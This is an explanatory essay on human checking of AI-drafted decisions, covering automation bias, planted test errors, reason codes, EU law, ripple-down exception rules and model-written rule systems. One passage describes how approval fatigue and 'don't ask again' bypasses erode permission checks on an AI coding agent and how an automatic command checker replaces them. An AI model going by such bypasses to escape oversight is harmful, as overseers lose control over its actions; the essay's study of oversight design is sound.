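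The clerk may lack a fact because the screen doesn't show it, as when the photograph of the kettle is behind a tab, or because the machine left it out of its output. The machine's omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, and they are common in drafted text. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a review of 12,999 sentences in which language models writing clinical notes invented material at a rate of 1.47 per cent and left material out at 3.45 per cent.

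Machines have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. A verifier therefore needs a list of what should be there, such as purchase date, fault, photograph and any mention of danger, because rereading the text won't reveal what is missing. But not every omission matters. The audit found six omissions in the discharge notes, and when the same six physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58 per cent of the time.

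Time pressure is easy to create by accident. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. With enough time, review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after human review. It also cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing one draft.

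Rare errors are hard to catch because a verifier who almost never finds one comes to see checking as pointless. If the software is wrong once in 500 requests, a clerk who handles 50 a day will encounter an error about once every two weeks. The coding testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The long run of harmless requests seems to have caused the drop, though tiredness could also explain it. Testers who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have contained a higher share of careless testers to begin with.

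The last failure occurs when verifiers notice a wrong proposal but let it through. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A clerk whose bonus depends on handling 30 requests an hour, and who has to explain each override to her manager, is formally allowed to refuse a proposal but has little practical freedom to do so. Even people who are free to act may not. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad score but rarely changed their own rating. So the shop should count an error as caught only if the verifier changes the decision that goes out.

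### Deciding first, and checking against the source

Having clerks decide before they see the proposal should reduce automation bias, and it also lets the shop measure the bias. Suppose clerks' own answers differ from the software's in 14 of 100 requests, but they reject only 6 of 100 proposals when they see the proposal first on similar requests. Seeing the proposal first then changes about 8 decisions in 100. A supervisor still has to check who was right in the 14, because a clerk should defer when the software's answer is better.

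Deciding before seeing the machine's proposal saves little labour and can make people stubborn. The experts who rarely revised their ratings ignored a lot of correct output as well as the planted errors. The shop could reserve the method for expensive or irreversible decisions, plus a small random share of ordinary ones to keep the measurement going.

Many designers instead explain the machine's reasons so that the clerk can judge them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This may be because an explanation can be true and clear but irrelevant. For the cracked kettle, the software's explanation would be "purchased 38 days ago; refund window 30 days", which gives the clerk a reason to agree but doesn't prompt them to look at the photograph.

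Evidence is more useful than argument if she can check it quickly. The same article reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a correlation, but it suggests making verification easier. Next to "fault: none reported", the screen could show the sentence in the customer's letter that led the software to that conclusion, along with the photograph and the relevant clause of the policy. The Chinese travel company's system already does part of this when it points to the words in an order that support its choice of price. But a link may lead only to evidence the machine used. A clerk who checks three linked sentences and finds them accurate may never read an unlinked fourth, in which the customer mentions smoke. The screen should therefore show the whole letter and highlight the linked passages in it.

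The shop can also ask the clerk about particular claims instead of asking whether the whole proposal looks right. She can answer "Does the photograph show damage?" in seconds, but only by looking at the photograph. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes a drawing program that takes a similar approach. It animates a sketch in steps, first dividing the lines into objects and then planning how each object moves, and it pauses after each step so that the user can accept, repair or regenerate the result. The eight people who tried it finished faster than by hand, with a median time saving of 71 per cent, and still felt in control. The experiment did not compare step-by-step checking with a single check at the end, so it is better evidence that the method is convenient than that it catches errors.

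Specific questions catch only the errors that somebody thought to ask about, and each one takes time to answer. For a refund, three or four questions based on the causes of past errors are probably enough, followed by one open question such as "Is there anything in the letter that the proposal doesn't account for?"

### Planted errors with known answers

The most direct way to test whether clerks notice wrong proposals is to put some in their queue. The shop takes real cases that the software once got wrong, changes the names and dates, and mixes them in with the original wrong proposals attached. If a clerk accepts one, the software holds the letter instead of sending it. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the altered command could not run it.

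If clerks catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate probably lies between about 60 and 78 per cent. The larger retailer could plant 100 errors within a week by placing 20 a day among its 1,000 requests, and would spend $10 a day on the extra checks. At the same proportion, the small shop would need five months, so it would do better to plant more for a few weeks and then stop.

One way planted errors can mislead is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. People who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones, and Litvak concedes that nobody knows how his 100 planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. Cases from the audit sample are better because at least one clerk has already missed each of them.

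Planted errors can also be too frequent. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used test reports with more errors than ordinary reports, 800 of which contained 117 errors in total. The researchers warn that their detection figures reflect ability under test conditions. If the refund software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and planted errors make up another 2 per cent, clerks see three times as many errors as they otherwise would, and may stay more alert than they will be once the planting stops. This extra alertness distorts the measurement, but it may also benefit customers, which is a reason to keep a few planted errors in the queue permanently.

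Staff will resent being tested with planted errors if it feels like a trap. The manager should tell clerks that some errors are planted, show them each one soon after they have decided on it, and use the results to fix the screen before blaming anyone. If most clerks miss the same planted error, the fault is probably in what the screen shows them.

### Limits on workload

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among the coding testers is a reason to limit how many checks one person does, but it doesn't show what the limit should be. A shop can find its own limit by comparing what share of planted errors clerks catch early and late in a shift. With the larger retailer's figures, the check loses money once clerks catch fewer than about 48 per cent of errors, so they should stop or change tasks well before that point.

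With a cap, the organisation has to pay for more clerks, let the remaining cases wait longer or pass them automatically. If it doesn't choose one of these options, the users will choose for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that by the summer of 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

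Anthropic responded by having an automatic checker handle most commands. When the checker blocks an action, the agent sometimes asks the user directly, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This reserves the person's attention for a few doubtful cases, but nobody looks at the dangerous commands that the checker wrongly allows. The testers caught few such commands, so the loss may be small for a typical user, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

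### Reason codes

A reason code is a short, fixed explanation that the verifier picks when she overrides a proposal. It lets a reviewer sort thousands of overrides without reading each case, and it can help train the system. Hospitals have used such codes with medication alerts for years, with mixed results. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 4.4 million alerts. Doctors overrode 95 per cent of the alerts, and 37.7 per cent had no recorded reason.

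A recorded reason may not mean much either. The most common reasons Poly and colleagues found were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". A pharmacist can look up past tolerance, but a doctor can click "will monitor" without monitoring anyone. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* therefore also looked at what doctors did after overriding. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

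Good codes name a fact that someone else can check, such as "photograph shows damage" or "courier's record shows late delivery". Five or six codes plus "other" should fit on one line. If clerks choose "other" for a third of overrides, the list needs revising.

The form should not make refusing a proposal harder than accepting it. If an override takes a click, a code and a sentence, and acceptance takes one click, the shop is penalizing clerks for disagreeing with the software. One remedy is to also ask for a reason on a random share of acceptances. "Checked photograph, no damage" takes as long to enter as "photograph shows damage", and recording a reason for acceptance gives an auditor something to test.

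### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software for recruitment, education and migration control. Their builders must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers can remain aware of it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

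These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. A company could satisfy much of the wording with a good manual, a trained clerk and a working stop button, even if the clerk catches only one error in seven. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that build on someone else's language model may not get the technical information they need from its maker, which makes it harder for their own customers to maintain meaningful oversight.

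Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each decision as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

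A dispute over a kettle is unlikely to come under either law, but a lender or an employer that uses the same process would need more than a log full of approvals to show that its reviewers actually check the proposals. Planted errors, reason codes and records of what the reviewer had on screen would all help.

### Whether people can do what oversight demands

Some critics think people cannot carry out these duties. Gaube and colleagues cite Green (2022) for the view that human oversight may not be possible in some settings, and they accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. The experiments support the critics where the job is to watch a long stream of output that is nearly always right. Training alone seems unlikely to solve this problem, since even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

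The usual reply is that the job can change. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people should monitor a system only at certain times or on certain occasions. If they have to intervene routinely, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system. He would also let them do more than reject a result, for example by changing a threshold for the current case or testing how a different rule would have handled past cases. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, so that one person corrects single outputs while another looks for patterns across weeks of results. A specialist who reviews a month of refusals might notice that none of them mention photographs, which a clerk handling one request could easily miss.

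Participants in the grading workshops preferred this sort of work. They would rather look for the AI's typical weaknesses and settle borderline grades than check every answer. But Faas and colleagues studied what people wanted from an oversight screen, and did not measure whether people would catch more errors in the redesigned job. Herrmann's proposals and the layered framework are also arguments about design, with little measurement to support them so far.

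Detection rates range from 14 to 89 per cent, so they clearly depend on the task, but a particular redesign may not raise a particular rate far enough. The critics' case is strongest against organisations that assume it will. An organisation can settle the question for any one desk by planting errors before and after the change and counting how many the clerks catch. If clerks still miss most of them, the shop should stop counting the clerk as a safeguard and spend the money on hard limits in the software and an easy way for customers to appeal.

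## Turning a corrected case into an exception rule

An override corrects one case, whereas an exception rule also corrects the machine's proposals for similar cases later. The hard part is adding the rule without changing proposals that were already right.

Ripple-down rules are a method for adding exceptions safely while the system stays in use. The person who spots the error writes the rule, without help from a programmer. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the method to engineers and pathologists who had struggled to maintain GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports.

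### From a wrong refund to a new rule

The rules form a tree. Each rule has a condition, a proposal and a cornerstone case, which is the stored case that prompted someone to write the rule. The software starts from a default rule that applies to every request, then tests the exceptions to it. If an exception's condition is true, the software tests the exceptions beneath it. If the condition is false, the software tries the next exception at the same level. The last rule whose condition was true supplies the proposal.

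Suppose the small shop refuses refunds by default, with one exception for anything bought in the past 30 days. The cornerstone case for this exception is an unused toaster returned on day 20. Then a customer returns a scorched frying pan on day 12. The software proposes a refund, but the clerk thinks the shop should refuse. She corrects the proposal as follows.

1. The software runs the case and finds the rule that gave the wrong proposal, here the 30-day rule.
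2. The clerk enters the right decision, "refuse".
3. The software shows her how the pan differs from the toaster. The pan is worn, it is a different product, and it came back eight days sooner.
4. She picks the difference that justifies her decision, "worn".
5. The software attaches "if worn, refuse" beneath the 30-day rule and saves the scorched pan as the new rule's cornerstone case.

A week later, another customer returns a worn pan on day 15 because a bad rivet let the handle come off. The software now proposes refusal, but the clerk wants to send a replacement. This time the software compares the pan with the scorched one. Both are worn, so she picks "faulty" to distinguish them, and the software adds a third layer.

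| Rule | When the software tests it | Condition | Proposal | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | Refuse | None |
| 1 | Always | Bought in the past 30 days | Refund | Unused toaster, day 20 |
| 2 | Rule 1 is true | Worn | Refuse | Scorched pan, day 12 |
| 3 | Rules 1 and 2 are true | Faulty | Replace | Worn pan with a bad rivet, day 15 |
| 4 | Rule 1 is false | Faulty and less than a year old | Replace | Cracked kettle, day 38 |

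The last row shows the cracked kettle that the software originally refused. The refusal came from the default rule, which has no cornerstone case, so the clerk had nothing to compare the kettle with and could have chosen any of its features for the exception rule. Rules at this level therefore need more care than those further down.

### What a new exception can change

The software reaches rule 3 only if rules 1 and 2 are true. Adding rule 3 can therefore change the proposal only for goods that are less than 30 days old, worn and faulty. The shop doesn't have to recheck late returns or unused goods, because the software treats them as it did before. If the rules were in one flat list, "if faulty, replace" might apply to every faulty item the shop sells.

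Rule 3 can still produce wrong proposals within its narrow group. Suppose a customer has ruined a pan's coating with steel wool, and the record lists the pan as worn and faulty. The software used to correctly propose refusal, but now it proposes a replacement. The cornerstone check could not have prevented this because it compared the new case only with the scorched pan. The clerk can add a fourth layer to correct the mistake, but only if she notices it.

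Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, measured how often corrections undo earlier ones. They used three collections of cases, on chess, tic-tac-toe and thyroid tests. For each collection, a machine-learning program derived a set of rules from all the cases. These rules stood in for the expert, supplying a justification whenever the growing rule tree made a mistake. The researchers kept retesting the tree on cases it had already seen. It got some wrong that it had once handled correctly, but its error rate on seen cases stayed well below its rate on new ones.

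The simulated experts never changed their minds, which made the test easier than real work. But they often had to pick a condition at random because their own rules had no suitable one, so Kang and colleagues expected real experts to do better. The researchers did no statistical analysis. The result supports the modest claim that cornerstone cases protect most, but not all, earlier corrections.

### Requests that need several answers

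The refund tree gives one proposal per request. If a toaster has smoked, though, the shop may need to refund the customer, start the safety procedure and notify the supplier. A later version of ripple-down rules can make several proposals for one request. The software tests every rule at the top level, follows each true one down through its exceptions, and reports the conclusion at the end of each path. If only the refund is wrong, the clerk can attach an exception that replaces it, or a "stopping rule" that removes it without replacing it. The other two proposals stay as they are.

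Checking is harder in this version because every stored case can reach a new rule at the top level. The rule must exclude all of them except those that should have the same conclusion, and a single feature may not be enough to do this. Suppose the clerk is writing a safety rule for an electric toaster that smells of burning, and the stored cases include a frying pan that smells of burning and an electric kettle that leaks. Neither "electric" nor "smells of burning" is enough alone, because the first also fits the kettle and the second also fits the pan.

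The software therefore shows her one stored case at a time. It starts with the pan, and she picks "electric". It then drops every stored case that isn't electric and shows her one that remains, the kettle. She adds "smells of burning". The rule is finished once no stored case with a different conclusion satisfies both conditions.

This would be impractical if she had to look at hundreds of cases. Kang and colleagues tested the most demanding arrangement, in which every new rule went at the top. Simulated experts with some expertise looked at an average of two to seven stored cases per rule, and even one that picked conditions at random never needed more than 19. But each case in these collections had only one right answer, so the experiment shows that the extra checking is manageable, not how well the method handles several conclusions.

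Real cases can also have so many features that a complete list of differences is too long to read. Richards reports that many systems have stopped using such lists when experts write rules. The expert compares the two cases herself, and the software checks that her condition separates them.

### Why the software asks for a difference

Developers of expert systems usually interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into general rules. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blamed this practice for the trouble with GARVAN-ES1. They argued that experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it.

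If a colleague asks the clerk why she refused the scorched pan, she will answer "because it's worn". This is a good reason to treat the pan differently from an unused toaster, but it is wrong as a general rule, since she did replace the worn pan that had a bad rivet. Compton and Jansen held that such justifications are accurate in context and cause problems only when taken out of it. A ripple-down tree keeps the context by storing the clerk's reason beneath the rule she was correcting, along with the case she had in mind.

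The argument is based on experience with one system, and "never" is a stronger claim than it requires. People only have to leave out conditions they take for granted, which is plausible for a busy clerk. The argument also applies more to judgement than to policy. The shop already wrote the 30-day limit as a general rule, so a programmer can enter it directly without waiting for a wrong proposal.

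### The record from hospital laboratories

The first large test was PEIRS, which added comments to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a doctor training in the specialty built about 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the system went into routine use and the rest afterwards. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

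Members of the PEIRS group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose product Labwizard uses the version that can give several conclusions for one case. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), by Compton, Peters, Edwards and Lavers, is the fullest record of its use and follows one laboratory for 29 months. In that time Labwizard interpreted about 6 million cases, and the laboratory's pathologists added over 16,000 rules.

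A rule took 77 seconds to add on average. Adding all 16,000 rules would have taken about 340 hours, or 12 hours a month, for a system that handled roughly 200,000 cases a month. The work is quick because the pathologist has usually already seen the feature that makes the comment wrong and only has to select it on the screen. The whole correction takes longer than 77 seconds, since someone must first read the report and find the error.

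Within five months, the laboratory was auto-passing over 80 per cent of its reports. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5 per cent of all reports, but they could edit only the ones they checked. If the figures were exactly 80 and 1.5 per cent, they would have edited 7.5 per cent of the reports they checked.

| Out of 1,000 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent without a check | 800 |
| Checked by a pathologist | 200 |
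| Edited | 15 |
| Edited, as a share of all reports | 1.5% |
| Edited, as a share of checked reports | 7.5% |

At these figures, pathologists changed 7.5 per cent, or about one in 13, of the reports they checked. If the laboratory auto-passed 90 per cent of reports and the number of edits stayed the same, pathologists would have changed 15 per cent of the reports they checked, but still 1.5 per cent of all reports. A laboratory that checked nothing would have an edit rate of zero. The 7.5 per cent rate can't be applied to the other 800 reports, because the laboratory presumably chose to check the kinds of report it trusted least. Only auditing a sample of the auto-passed reports would show their error rate.

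The paper also reports on two knowledge bases (collections of rules) for the same sub-domain of pathology, one with 1,036 rules and the other with 9,307. At 77 seconds a rule, that is about 22 hours of work for the first and 199 for the second. The subject alone can hardly explain a ninefold difference. The people who built the larger one may have wanted more specific comments, covered rarer cases or repeated themselves, but the number of rules doesn't show which. A manager should therefore decide how finely the shop wants to distinguish between customers before asking how many exception rules its refund desk needs.

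Later records agree with the main findings. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues examined several years of logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems. They found that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly, whatever the size or age of the knowledge base. But most of this evidence comes from people with a financial interest in the method, including Compton, and the company supplied the logs. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* also reports that nearly every known industrial user had a key person who had worked with the method before, so it has rarely spread on its reputation alone.

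Richards notes that laboratories went on adding rules after the company began charging by use, which they would be unlikely to do if the comments were worthless. This is some independent evidence that pathologists valued the system, but it doesn't show how often its comments were right.

A project at IBM compared ripple-down rules with other methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. The rules did about as well as a commercial tool and two statistical methods on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, and much better on addresses from all over India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that this was because the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should be, while the learned methods reflected the statistics of one area. A researcher who had programmed PEIRS introduced the method at IBM, so this comparison is not fully independent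 either.

### Repeated rules and the order of cases

A correction that affects only one branch of the tree must be repeated in every other branch that needs it. If the shop decides never to replace clearance items, a clerk must add that exception beneath rule 3 for recent purchases and beneath rule 4 for older ones. She will probably add the second exception only after another customer has received the wrong proposal.

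Kang and colleagues thought that the version with several conclusions reduced this repetition, because fewer rules are hidden in one branch. But it creates another kind of repetition, because two paths can lead to the same wrong conclusion and each needs its own correction. Richards says that in commercial systems, the expert writes the first correction and the system automatically copies it to the other paths.

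The tree also depends on which case arrives first. Suppose the pan with the bad rivet had come back before the scorched one. The clerk would have compared it with the unused toaster, picked "faulty", and put "if faulty, replace" directly beneath the 30-day rule. After the scorched pan arrived, she would have added "if worn, refuse" at the same level. Both trees handle the two pans correctly, but for a kettle that arrives cracked and unworn on day 5, the original tree proposes a refund and the alternative tree proposes a replacement.

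Neither clerk made a mistake, but neither considered an item that was both unworn and faulty. Kang and colleagues ran simulations with each collection of cases in nine random orders, and results varied less in the version with several conclusions. The shop can look for the problem by running a few hundred old requests through the tree and reading what it proposes for combinations that no cornerstone case covers.

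Deep trees are also hard to read. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) includes a tree with exceptions nested five layers deep. To know when a rule at the bottom applies, a reader has to combine its condition with those of all the rules above it and check that none of the exceptions the software tries first applies. The clerk can add a rule without doing this, but a supervisor has to do it to learn what the shop's policy has become.

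### One person's taste, and policies that change

An exception rule turns one clerk's decision into the proposal for every similar case. This is useful if she noticed a fact the software had left out, but less so if she is just stricter than her colleagues. Suppose another clerk would have given the customer with the scorched pan half her money back. When the next scorched pan arrives, he overrides the refusal, and the software prompts him to enter how this case differs from the stored one. He can't truthfully name a difference if the only thing that has changed is which clerk is on duty.

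The check can therefore expose a disagreement, as Richards suggests when she says it makes experts compare each decision with earlier ones. It can also hide the disagreement if the expert gives up and picks "diameter 28 cm". The form needs a "no relevant difference" button that sends both cases to a supervisor, who decides the policy.

Some corrections should not become rules. If the clerk refunds a late return because the shop lost the customer's first letter, she is making a one-off exception. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that makes this distinction for coding agents before it stores a user's correction. Its test set had 192 instructions, made by phrasing 24 recurring requests in eight ways. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task and postponed a decision on all 24 whose scope was unclear. The researchers wrote each instruction so that its wording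 determined the right answer, but a clerk's note will often be vaguer, so the shop can ask her whether she would decide the next such case the same way.

Old rules cause trouble when the policy changes. In the purest form of the method, as Richards explains, people never change or delete a rule, but only add exceptions to it. Suppose the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. An unused blender comes back on day 18, the software proposes a refund, and the clerk tries to add "if more than 14 days old, refuse". The software checks her condition against past decisions and rejects it because it is also true of the toaster from day 20, whose stored decision is a refund under the old policy.

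Someone therefore has to review the cornerstone cases whenever the policy changes, and either re-decide or retire the ones affected. If "within the refund window" is defined in one place and every rule refers to it, the shop only has to change 30 to 14 once. But that change affects every branch that uses the definition, so the software should rerun all the cornerstone cases and show the supervisor every proposal that has changed.

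Rules can also go out of date without anyone announcing it, for example when a supplier fixes a faulty rivet. Richards describes a technique called credentials, which counts how often each rule has supplied a conclusion and how often the expert accepted it. If clerks used to accept 95 per cent of a rule's proposals but accept only 60 per cent this month, somebody should check the rule. A steady 95 per cent is less informative, since clerks also accept wrong proposals.

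A related technique warns the user about unfamiliar cases. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims for a system that recognises when a case is beyond its competence and asks for help. In one version that Richards describes, the software keeps a profile of the values it has seen with each conclusion and warns the user if a new case falls outside it. At the refund desk, it might warn the clerk the first time a rule written for saucepans is applied to a $900 coffee machine. The designers found that they also needed filters to suppress pointless warnings, such as those about a male patient's ovulation data. Without filters, the warnings could lead to alert fatigue.

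### Letting a language model write the rules

In a ripple-down system, a person chooses every condition. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) gives that job to a language model and uses a held-out test to decide which rules to keep. The finished rules can run without the language model. In the main experiment, they took 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1.5 seconds for asking the model directly.

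The main task was to find personal information in European Court of Human Rights decisions so that someone could remove it. The researchers used 1,000 short passages for learning and another 600 for the final test. RuleChef sets aside a fifth of the learning passages and works from the rest as follows.

1. The language model reads the task description and some labelled examples, and writes rules in the form of text-search patterns.
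2. The software runs the rules and groups their failures by type, such as missed items and false alarms.
3. The model sees a sample from each group, the current rules with their scores, and any corrections or comments from people. It proposes a patch, which can add, change or delete rules.
4. The software tries the patched rules on the passages it set aside. It keeps the patch only if the overall score does not fall or precision improves.

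Precision is the share of the items the rules find that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the rules find. The overall score, F1, combines the two and is high only when both are high. RuleChef puts users' corrections among the examples available to the model, never among the passages it sets aside for testing.

When two rules disagree, the one with the higher priority wins, and precision on the set-aside passages breaks ties. The software marks down precision that rests on few cases, using a standard formula, the Wilson lower bound. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a rule that was right in 95 of 100 cases has a lower bound of 89 per cent, so it takes precedence over a rule that was right in 2 of 2, whose lower bound is only 34 per cent.

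Kovács and colleagues added the parts of the process one at a time to find out which ones matter. They separated items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, from items defined by meaning, such as people and places.

| Version | F1, regular format | F1, defined by meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes rules once | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Adds patches without a held-out test | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
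| Adds the held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| Adds a second model to direct the work, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| The same, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Patching without a test improved the score for people and places but lowered the score for dates and numbers by 11 points. Patching with the test raised both scores. This is the most useful result for anyone who plans to let a model write exceptions, because it suggests that plausible patches do damage when nobody tests them. The effect of the second model is less clear because each row comes from a single run. Repeated runs of some versions differed by about three points in either direction, so the gap between 83.5 and 81.7 may be due to chance.

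The researchers also tried correcting the finished rules by hand. They read the rules, found three faults and wrote one sentence of feedback about each. In one, they told the model never to treat patterns like "1432/03" as quantities, because they are case numbers. The repair took 92 seconds and two calls to the model.

| Type of item | Feedback given? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
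| Codes and case numbers | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates and times | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Nationality, profession and similar | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

One sentence of feedback greatly improved the score for quantities, though it remained poor, and the other two sentences had little effect. The score for nationality and profession fell by 2.7 points although nobody had criticised those rules. RuleChef lets the model alter any rule when it writes a patch, and the rules compete for the same words, so fixing one rule can change the results of others. The researchers also chose which faults to criticise, and a user who knew the rules less well might have complained about something less important.

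Rules of this kind tend to be precise but incomplete. On a separate task, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, 126 rules covered 62.5 per cent of the questions with 97.6 per cent precision. Asking the language model directly covered all the questions with 98 per cent precision. A shop could use its rules where they apply and send the remaining requests to a model or a clerk.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system whose rules are in ordinary language. When a rule gives a wrong prediction, a model writes an exception into it, and performance on a validation set determines which versions stay. One rule predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if the disease is unstable at discharge, except when the patient is stable and treatment has not begun. With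 such a rulebook, a language model's score for predicting readmission rose from 0.517 to 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers prefer standalone rules because a reader can check or edit each one without the others, whereas a rule deep in a tree depends on everything before it. Standalone rules answer the complaint about unreadable trees, but they lose the guarantee that a new exception affects only one branch.

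### Cornerstone checks and held-out tests

The two checks catch different mistakes. Suppose the shop has 400 past requests for which a supervisor has established the right decision, and a patch corrects six of the software's proposals but makes two correct ones wrong. A held-out test of overall accuracy would accept the patch because it reduces the number of errors by four. But if one of the two new errors is the toaster that smoked, the patch does more harm than good. A cornerstone check would reject the patch if the toaster were a stored case that the new rule could reach, however many other cases improved.

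A cornerstone check can also pass a bad rule. If the clerk had picked "frying pan" instead of "worn" as the reason to refuse the scorched pan, her rule would still have separated the pan from the toaster, but it would also have refused a refund on every unused frying pan returned within 30 days. A held-out test would probably reject that rule if the 400 requests included a few unused pans.

The held-out test is weakest on rare exceptions. If a situation comes up once in 500 requests, there is about a 45 per cent chance that none of the 400 test requests contains it. A patch for that situation then leaves the score unchanged and passes, whether it is good or bad. RuleChef also finishes by dropping any rule whose removal does not lower the held-out score, so it could delete a correct rule about smoking toasters because no toaster in the sample had smoked. The cornerstone method keeps the rule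 because one real case was enough to justify it.

A cornerstone check is also easier to set up. It needs only the cases that clerks have already corrected, so the shop can use it from the first day. A held-out test needs several hundred requests with reliable answers, and the shop has to replace them from time to time, because if it tests dozens of patches on the same 400 requests, some will pass by luck.

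A shop that lets a language model draft its exceptions has time to run both checks, since a computer finishes them in seconds. It should reject any patch that changes the decision on a current cornerstone case or lowers accuracy on the held-out requests. It should also exempt rules about dangerous goods from automatic deletion. When the two checks disagree, a supervisor should read the cases whose proposals changed, since there will usually be only a few and she will learn more from them than from the score.

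## Training a model on what verifiers changed

A clerk can write an exception rule only if she can name the feature that justified her correction. Sometimes she can't, as when she rejects a claim because the letter and the photograph don't quite fit together and no single condition describes the problem. If the larger retailer stores thousands of these corrections, it can train a model on them, and the model may learn patterns that nobody has put into words. But the retailer has to work out what each correction means, and some are mistakes.

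### What to record for each case

| Record | For the cracked kettle | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Letter, photograph and order record as they stood when the clerk decided | The model trains on facts that arrived later |
| Proposal | "Refuse", its probability and the software version | Nobody can tell which version made the mistake |
| Options shown | Refuse, replace | The clerk seems to have turned down options she never saw |
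| Response | Rejected after 40 seconds | A time-out looks like an acceptance |
| Final decision | Replace | The shop knows only that refusal was wrong |
| Who decided | Clerk 7, four years at the desk | A trainee's guess counts as much as an expert's judgement |
| Reason | "Photograph shows damage" | A missing fact looks like a difference of opinion |
| Later outcome | No further complaint after 60 days | Nobody can check whether the clerk was right |

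Software can and should fill in most of these automatically, because asking people takes time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, had 40 of Airbnb's customer-support staff annotate more than 5,000 cases while they worked. For each case, staff compared two drafted replies, recorded whether they used one and why, rated the documents behind it, and named any document the software had missed. Each of these four steps typically took one to two minutes, which is far too long for a refund check that takes a minute in all.

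The researchers also tested whether staff could annotate after replying to the customer. The delay made little difference for three of the steps, but for missing documents, reviewers agreed with 76.5 per cent of the annotations made at once and 63.9 per cent of those made later. So if a clerk has to type only one thing before closing a case, it should be what information she needed but didn't have.

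### What each response reveals

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats clinicians' overrides as preference data, meaning evidence that a person thought one action better than another in a particular case. Developers already train language models on such comparisons.

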